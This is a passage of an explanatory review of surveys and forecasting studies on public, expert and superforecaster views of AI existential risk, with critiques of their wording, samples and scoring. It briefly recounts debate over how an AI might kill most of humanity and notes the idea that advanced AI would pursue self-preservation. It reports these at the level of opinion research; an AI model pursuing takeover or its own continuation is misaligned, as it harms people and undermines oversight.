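For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

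The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
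| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained significant. The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. An increase of 0.28 is 7% of the five-point scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the increase was about 3% of the range and could have been chance.

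The question also mixed capability with probability. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think AI is capable of causing a disaster without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about impact and about likelihood within ten years. Their article plots each group's likelihood ratings but doesn't estimate how much the catastrophe headlines changed the rated likelihood of a catastrophe, so the clearest result is about what people think AI could do.

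The experiments were mainly meant to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms that AI already causes, as many critics claim. There is little sign that it does. The one worrying result was the fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. June's result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, but a simple average of the two experiments still gives a fall of about 0.16, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

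In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, but these ratings are hard to take literally, because someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher.

The distraction argument is partly about institutions, which these experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which is generally sceptical of the argument, accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

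### A talk at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might have a larger effect than five headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who had criticised Carlsmith's 5% estimate as too low, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report surveys of the audience from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both.

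The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of the bands to describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift sound larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and the other 54 chose the same band both times. A median can jump by a whole band when only a few people near the middle cross a boundary. With midpoints, a change from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, and a change from 41% to 59% would not count at all.

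The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 57% put the risk at 40% or more, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be more open to its argument than others, or their views may shift less because they already accept most of it. Either way, the shift is a poor guide to how the general public would react.

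Comparisons with AI researchers are also hard to make. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from one that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the forecast conditional, so anyone who expects governments to step in should give a higher answer than they would to the original question. Kestin and Soares also had people choose from seven bands instead of writing a number. The middle band, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", and a person with no idea might well choose it. The lowest band covered everything under 5%, so people who thought the chance was 3% had to give the same answer as people who thought it was one in a million.

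The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and the survey can't show whether they still agreed a month later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

Audience members who knew less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Of the 15 people who knew only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the larger rise among the newcomers. They may have had good reason to change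 their minds, if they learned arguments that the others already knew. They may also have been less able to spot weaknesses in what they heard. Their confidence rose the most too, but a persuasive bad argument could have raised it as easily as a good one.

### The case for concrete messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction are the wrong way to win public support, and that concrete, personal harms such as lost jobs and damage to children mobilise people better. They want a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI. They take extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to find that warnings about it fail, but one of their organisations, the Seismic Foundation, produced much of the polling they rely on.

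Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes stories of rapid AI progress such as AI 2027 seem unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to AI.

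Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and those about children also scored highly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last.

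This is good evidence of how the themes rank, because extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and the method stops people from calling every message compelling. But that also means some theme must finish last, even if all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition. The survey recorded what people said would move them, not whether they acted. The highest-scoring theme has another problem. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

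The psychological explanations fit these results poorly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about children should also have scored lower, since focus-group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about mental health, even though mental health is personal and such weapons are remote from most people's lives. Vivid stories also did worse than a plain statement of the risk.

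The six themes differ in subject, so we can't tell from the survey whether people preferred some messages because they were more concrete. People may prefer messages about jobs because they think job losses are more likely, as participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought about present harms in general. A fairer test would describe the same danger concretely to one group and abstractly to another. The As-If Machine experiments came closer to this, and their personal stories increased support for action, though only slightly when the subject was science funding.

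Trippenbach and colleagues' own figures don't show more concern about everyday harms than about loss of control either. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In the polls they cite on loss of control over AI, concern was also around 60%. These issues may differ more in what people would do about them than in how many people worry about them.

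They also wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has since reported that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read the same warnings, so political loyalties probably affect how people respond to them.

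### Harm to oneself and harm to others

If distance made risks seem smaller, we might expect people to worry more about themselves than about strangers or people not yet born. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report how many American adults in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed that robots or AIs "may be harmful to" each of these groups.

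| Who may suffer harm | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |

Agreement rose with social distance in both years. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a similar pattern for work, with more people worrying about AI's effect on overall employment than on their own livelihoods.

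Social distance need not have caused either result, because a consistent person could give the answers in the table without feeling any differently about near and distant people. An American who thinks that AI may harm her personally has to agree that it may harm people in the USA, since she is one of them. But AI could easily harm some of the other 300 million or more people in the country without harming her. Future generations will also live with more capable systems, and for longer.

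A more revealing survey would ask half of its sample about themselves and the other half about the average American. If people judged both accurately, the two averages should match, because the respondents are a sample of Americans. Higher answers for the average American would suggest that people exempt themselves from the risk, although that could reflect optimism about themselves rather than psychological distance.

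### How the wording changes the polls

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 47.9% of people also agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports an average response to the same statement of 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the side of disagreement. Depending on which figure they used, a journalist could write that nearly half of Americans expect extinction or that the average American doubts it.

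Survey results are more consistent when the questions about AI are broader. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys by different pollsters, all of which recruited people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The table shows three of these surveys, along with a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

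| Pollster (2026) | What people chose between | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% | Offered |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast or too slowly | 64% | 8% | About a quarter |

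Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but the positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Roser attributes the difference to many people choosing a middle answer when they can. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, so the size of the negative majority is much less stable than its direction.

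The wording also affects how partisan the subject looks. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The pace of development had become a political dispute by then. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) explain in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one because of competition with China.

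*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, so the American majority does not extend to the rest of the world.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents could be concerned without thinking extinction likely, because the question asked only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. In the same month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a smaller majority for a more definite outcome. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe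 there is a risk, which is reasonable if "a risk" isn't read as a likely event. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

### Stable directions and unstable numbers

These majorities are compatible with the survey of graduates whose median estimate of extinction from AI was 2% on one scale and 1 in 30 million on another. The office worker can be sure that AI worries her more than it excites her without knowing which of those numbers is closer to the truth. She only has to compare two feelings to answer Pew's question, but to give a probability she has to turn a feeling into a number. The values she can choose from differ by factors of thousands, and the scale in front of her may be the only guide she has.

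Concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be, so her estimate could change a lot without changing her answer to Quinnipiac. Opinion polls are stable partly because of this insensitivity, and a poll with only a few possible answers would probably have missed most of the shift in the Harvard audience's views.

General attitudes toward AI may also help keep public opinion stable. Bullock and colleagues found that people who agreed with one of the four AIMS statements about harm, including the one about extinction, strongly tended to agree with the others. The answers were consistent enough to combine into a single index of perceived risk, and people who scored higher on it were much more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Many respondents may have an overall feeling about AI that shapes their answer to any question about it. This would keep the direction of their answers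 steady even if they had never thought about extinction before the interview. It would also mean that polls on different dangers partly measure the same feeling.

### Spontaneous and prompted concern

Far fewer people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they answer in their own words than when they choose from a list that includes it. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. YouGov had asked a similar question in Britain in 2023 but let people choose up to three causes from a list.

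| Cause of extinction | Written without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People without a list nearly always gave three answers, while those with a list seem to have chosen about two. That would explain why most causes were given more often without a list. AI was given less often, even though people gave more answers overall. So was nuclear war, but some people wrote only "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately.

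Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of extinction from AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, which would be a case of unpacking. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

A third reason helps explain why even 17% is so far below Quinnipiac's 73%. Both British surveys let respondents choose no more than three threats, whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI alone. Someone who thinks climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic are each more likely to end humanity would leave AI out, even if she were very concerned about it. The polls also come from different countries and were taken two or three years apart, during which AI became far more capable and more prominent in the news.

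These results therefore don't mean that only 9% of people believe AI could cause extinction, or that 73% think about it in everyday life. A pollster could learn more by asking the open question first, then asking everyone who didn't mention AI whether they had thought of it.

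## Why experts, forecasters and the public give different answers

Experts, forecasters and the public also disagree about AI catastrophe when they answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters thought a much smaller AI disaster was more likely than experts did. The public thought it least likely, although most Americans say in polls that they are worried about AI.

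Experts may give different answers because they are closer to the subject and think about it more concretely, or because worried people are more likely to become experts and answer surveys. The groups may also start from different assumptions about how often the world changes drastically, or read the questions differently.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages.

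| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. For 2030, it was 200 times as high.

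The teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics argued that this would be difficult because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants replied that it might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

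Few participants changed their minds, despite the bonuses for giving persuasive reasons. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody could soon embarrass them by proving them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern is weak evidence of bias, however, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

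Participants gave more practical reasons in the discussion below the institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details of his forecast. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss complicated subjects and wanted calls. But a smaller follow-up project that included video calls also produced little agreement, so better conversations might not have helped much.

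### The 2026 panel

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The table's other rows come from the institute's survey of the previous month.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an event by the end of 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
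| Year by which AI will probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters gave the highest probability that AI would cause a serious disaster, but they were also the most positive about its overall effect. The public was the least positive, yet its probability of a disaster was only half that of superforecasters. A general feeling for or against AI therefore can't explain why the groups' probabilities differ.

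The public's answers make more sense given how fast people expect AI to improve. Someone who thinks AI won't complete a day's programming until 2037 has less reason to expect it to be running power grids and weapons soon. She might still fear that AI will take her job, weaken her judgment and leave her with fewer friends, but none of these would count as an event that kills 50 people.

### Closeness to the subject

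If being close to AI raises risk estimates by making people think concretely, AI specialists should be more pessimistic than superforecasters, as they were in the tournament. But thinking through detailed scenarios should also have raised the superforecasters' estimates. Those estimates barely changed, even though the superforecasters spent months reading and arguing about nanobots, engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

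In 2026, the superforecasters also gave the smaller disaster a higher chance than the experts did, although the experts included technical staff at leading AI companies. The public's low estimate fits the explanation better, since most people have little contact with AI research. But in 2022, the public's median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, well above the superforecasters'. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because the public's estimate fell to 1 in 30 million when people answered on the other response scale.

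The most relevant survey of experts is Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

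However, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than others with machine learning itself. People in industry, who presumably work most directly with AI systems, agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Concern therefore seems to be linked to knowing the arguments about danger rather than knowing the technology. These averages are rough, since the sample included no more than ten safety researchers and fewer than 20 people from industry.

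Field suggests that communicating these ideas better would help, but his survey can't show that learning them makes people worried, because people who were already worried may have chosen to read about safety. He also found that 42% agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Someone who expects such AI in 2150 could agree without thinking about it abstractly, so this result isn't clear evidence of an effect of psychological distance. No study appears to have measured how abstractly AI experts and superforecasters think about catastrophe, so there is very little direct evidence for this explanation.

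### Who becomes an expert and who takes part

People who think AI might end humanity have an especially good reason to study it, so a group of specialists may have been worried before they gained any expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to comments beneath the tournament announcement that quote the full report. The effective altruism movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat.

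A difference of this size could move the median a great deal. Suppose 42 of 100 experts come from a worried community and all give higher answers than the other 58. The median is then roughly the 50th-lowest answer, which is the 86th percentile of the other 58, so it reflects the view of a fairly pessimistic outsider rather than a typical one. If only nine of the 100 came from that community, the median would be around the 55th percentile of the other 91. This example exaggerates the effect, because not everyone who attends a meeting is worried, and the 42% covers experts on all the risks in the tournament.

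Participants could also drop out, and about 51% of the experts did, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. The remaining experts' median would be too high if those who left were mostly sceptics who found the exercise pointless, and too low if they were mostly worried people who found it frustrating.

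The 2026 panel gives some support to the idea that selection raised the tournament's figures. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, compared with the tournament's 30 or so AI specialists. The panel experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress. Both are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming a particular pace of progress, even though AI has advanced greatly since 2022. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 question required AI to cause the catastrophe directly.

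Selection can't fully explain the different answers, since superforecasters are a selected group too. It also doesn't show who is right. A doctor who studied cancer because she feared it may still know more about it than other people do.

### Different starting points

A forecaster can start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it for the case at hand. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that people who disagreed about AI started from very different comparisons. Sceptics, most of them superforecasters, tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Worried experts started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

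In the tournament, people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear war. Specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was similar. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggests that people may differ in their underlying beliefs about how fragile the world is.

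Reliance on past frequencies also helps explain why the order changed in 2026. Nothing like human extinction has happened, so a forecaster who relies on past frequencies will start with a probability near zero. Smaller disasters have many precedents. The panel most often expected a major AI event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and forecasters can look up how often power grids fail and cyberattacks succeed. A superforecaster can therefore expect a serious AI accident while thinking extinction very unlikely.

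People who rely on precedent should also respond more to events than to arguments, and superforecasters did. The panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank 7 and the rise of humans ranks 10. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace all human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of about 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

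The two sides agreed more over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Some of this agreement comes from the broader question, which included outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as very low human wellbeing. But the estimates suggest that many sceptics expect AI to become dangerous eventually and disagree mainly about how soon.

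Different starting points fit the tournament results better than the other explanations do. But those starting points depend on whether people think AI resembles earlier inventions or a new species, and counting past events cannot settle that question. This account also explains little about the public's answers, because nobody seems to have studied the public's starting points in the same way.

### Different readings of the question

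The tournament's organisers defined extinction precisely, but the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion. This suggests that the groups didn't disagree only because they had different events in mind.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) also gives little support to this explanation. It classified the root disagreements in arguments about extinction from AI, and only about 3% concerned definitions. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements, compared with 29% of the premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 26% of the root disagreements and 11% of the premises.

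The meaning of "catastrophe" matters much more when we compare one survey with another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study by Saeri and colleagues, reports that experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The 2026 panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. The two groups may not disagree much, because the threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths in the first study and about 800 million in the second.

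The pseudonymous forum writer titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panellists probably misread the question about their colleagues' votes. But misreading would make experts' answers differ from superforecasters' only if one group did it more often or in a different direction, and there is no good evidence of that.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

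By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
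| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts' fears about extinction are also more accurate, because experts may expect technology in general to advance faster. They were further off than superforecasters on two other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Experts also expected machines to remove about 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed, and superforecasters expected 32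 times as much.

Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, but didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

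The people who forecast the near future best were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risks. This may be because there are only 38 results so far, and many were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions do little to distinguish people who understand AI from people who don't. More results will arrive in 2030, but even someone who clearly did best on those questions might not be better at judging the risk of a catastrophe in 2080.

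### Predicting what other people will say

The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued for new methods of this kind, because ordinary tournaments depend on feedback that comes far too slowly for existential risk.

The institute compared the best-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group and found that the top scorers were less worried. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the top scorers and 0.38% overall. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the top scorers and 3% overall, though the top fifth of the experts was only five people.

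People who understand other people's views may make better forecasts because they have considered more arguments. The institute says there is evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But if better forecasting were why the top reciprocal scorers were less worried, people who were accurate on short-range questions should have been less worried too, and the later review found no such pattern.

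However, a forecaster can agree with the crowd and still be wrong. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. In a tournament where most people gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that everyone else agreed. If the institute had recruited mostly pessimists, the same method might have favoured them.

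The superforecasters' results support this objection. They scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. The institute acknowledges that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another.

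### The spread within each group

Estimates vary much more within each group than between the groups. In the tournament, some superforecasters put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, and the others' estimates differed by a factor of up to 100 billion. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ran from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Field gives an example from outside the tournament. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Both know the subject well, so expertise and familiarity can't explain their disagreement.

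The AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a scale where each step multiplies the probability by ten. The middle of that range is about 3%, so the median would be about 3% even if hardly anyone believed that figure, and it is not evidence of a consensus.

This also makes the median sensitive to who takes part. Suppose 30 experts are spread evenly over that range, ten for each tenfold increase. If the organisers replaced five of the more worried experts with firm sceptics, the median would fall from about 3% to about 1%, although nobody had changed their mind.

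## Elicitation protocols that reduce framing effects

Better questions can reduce the influence of wording, response scales and examples, but they can't correct for who agrees to answer. Researchers have proposed or tested a remedy for each of these influences. Most of the remedies measure a distortion or make answers more consistent, which is useful even though nobody can check the resulting estimates against the true risk of an AI catastrophe.

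### Random wordings

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned question wordings and published the results for each, which is the most basic protection against framing effects. Without this, readers would not have known that format alone moved a forecast by 17 years.

This method measures framing effects but doesn't remove them. Researchers can compare only the wordings they thought of, and if all of these push answers upwards, publishing the results side by side will make the answers look more trustworthy than they are. The method also needs roughly 930 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of mentioning loss of control. A panel of 339 experts split into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

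### Two formats for the same person

Researchers can find out whether an individual would contradict herself by asking the same person in two ways and sending back answers that conflict.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, did this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (U), the probability of some nearer event (C), and the probability of U if C happened. Consistent answers must satisfy

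P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U|C).

Someone who gives 0.1% for the catastrophe, 5% for the nearer event and 10% for a catastrophe after that event has contradicted herself, because the last two figures imply a risk of at least 0.5%. The researchers asked people to revise such answers. Of 647 sets of forecasts, they dropped six because the person declined to revise or the revision was still inconsistent. They dropped another seven that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the nearer event didn't happen. There were presumably more than six contradictions before people were asked to revise.

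Some evidence suggests that consistent people are also more accurate. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues report that giving more weight to people whose probabilities obey the rules of logic can improve a group's combined estimate. But consistency tests are easy to pass, even for someone who answers 0% to every question about catastrophe. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that evaluates AI forecasters, found that simple checks catch only very bad forecasters.

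Asking a question in two formats also creates a problem, because people remember their first answer and may adjust the second to match. Researchers can randomise which format comes first and report the first answers separately. They should also avoid hinting at which answer to change, since people can resolve a contradiction by changing the better of their two answers.

### Quantile and probability formats

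Fixed-years questions are a version of the probability format, and fixed-probabilities questions are a version of the quantile format. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, compared the two formats in a series of surveys of 1,147 people. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges, such as 80 to 85 roubles. In the quantile format, they gave five rates that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below.

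| Measure of reliability | Quantile format | Probability format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy that the three surveys in between could predict | 66% | 17% |
| Consistency of accuracy across six questions, from 0 to 1 (range for five sets, first survey) | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.06 to 0.50 |

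The quantile format was much better at identifying people who forecast well, but this doesn't show that quantile answers are closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different formulas, and their simulations suggest that some of the advantage comes from the scoring. In the probability format, nearly everyone got a similar score when an outcome was unsurprising, and a poor forecaster with extreme probabilities could get a perfect score by luck when it was surprising. Some people also misunderstood the quantile questions and gave rates that fell as the percentages rose.

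The quantile format is hard to use for extinction, which either happens or doesn't. A researcher could ask for the year by which the chance reaches 10%, but someone who puts the total risk at 3% has no year to give. It might work better to ask what number of deaths caused by AI by 2100 has a 1% chance of being exceeded. An answer of 1 billion implies at least a 1% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of today's population. Nobody appears to have tested this. In surveys about AI progress, researchers who choose the quantile format for its reliability will also tend to get earlier dates.

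### Scales for very small probabilities

Percentages are awkward for probabilities far below 1%. On a logarithmic scale, each step stands for a tenfold change, so 1 in 100,000 is as easy to choose as 1 in 10. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposes describing a probability p by −log₁₀(p). The table also includes the public's two median estimates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

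| Event | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a seven with two dice | 1 in 6 | 0.8 |
| *Extinction from AI, answered as a percentage* | 2% | 1.7 |
| A person's birthday falling tomorrow | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Lightning striking a given American this year | 1 in 280,000 | 5.4 |
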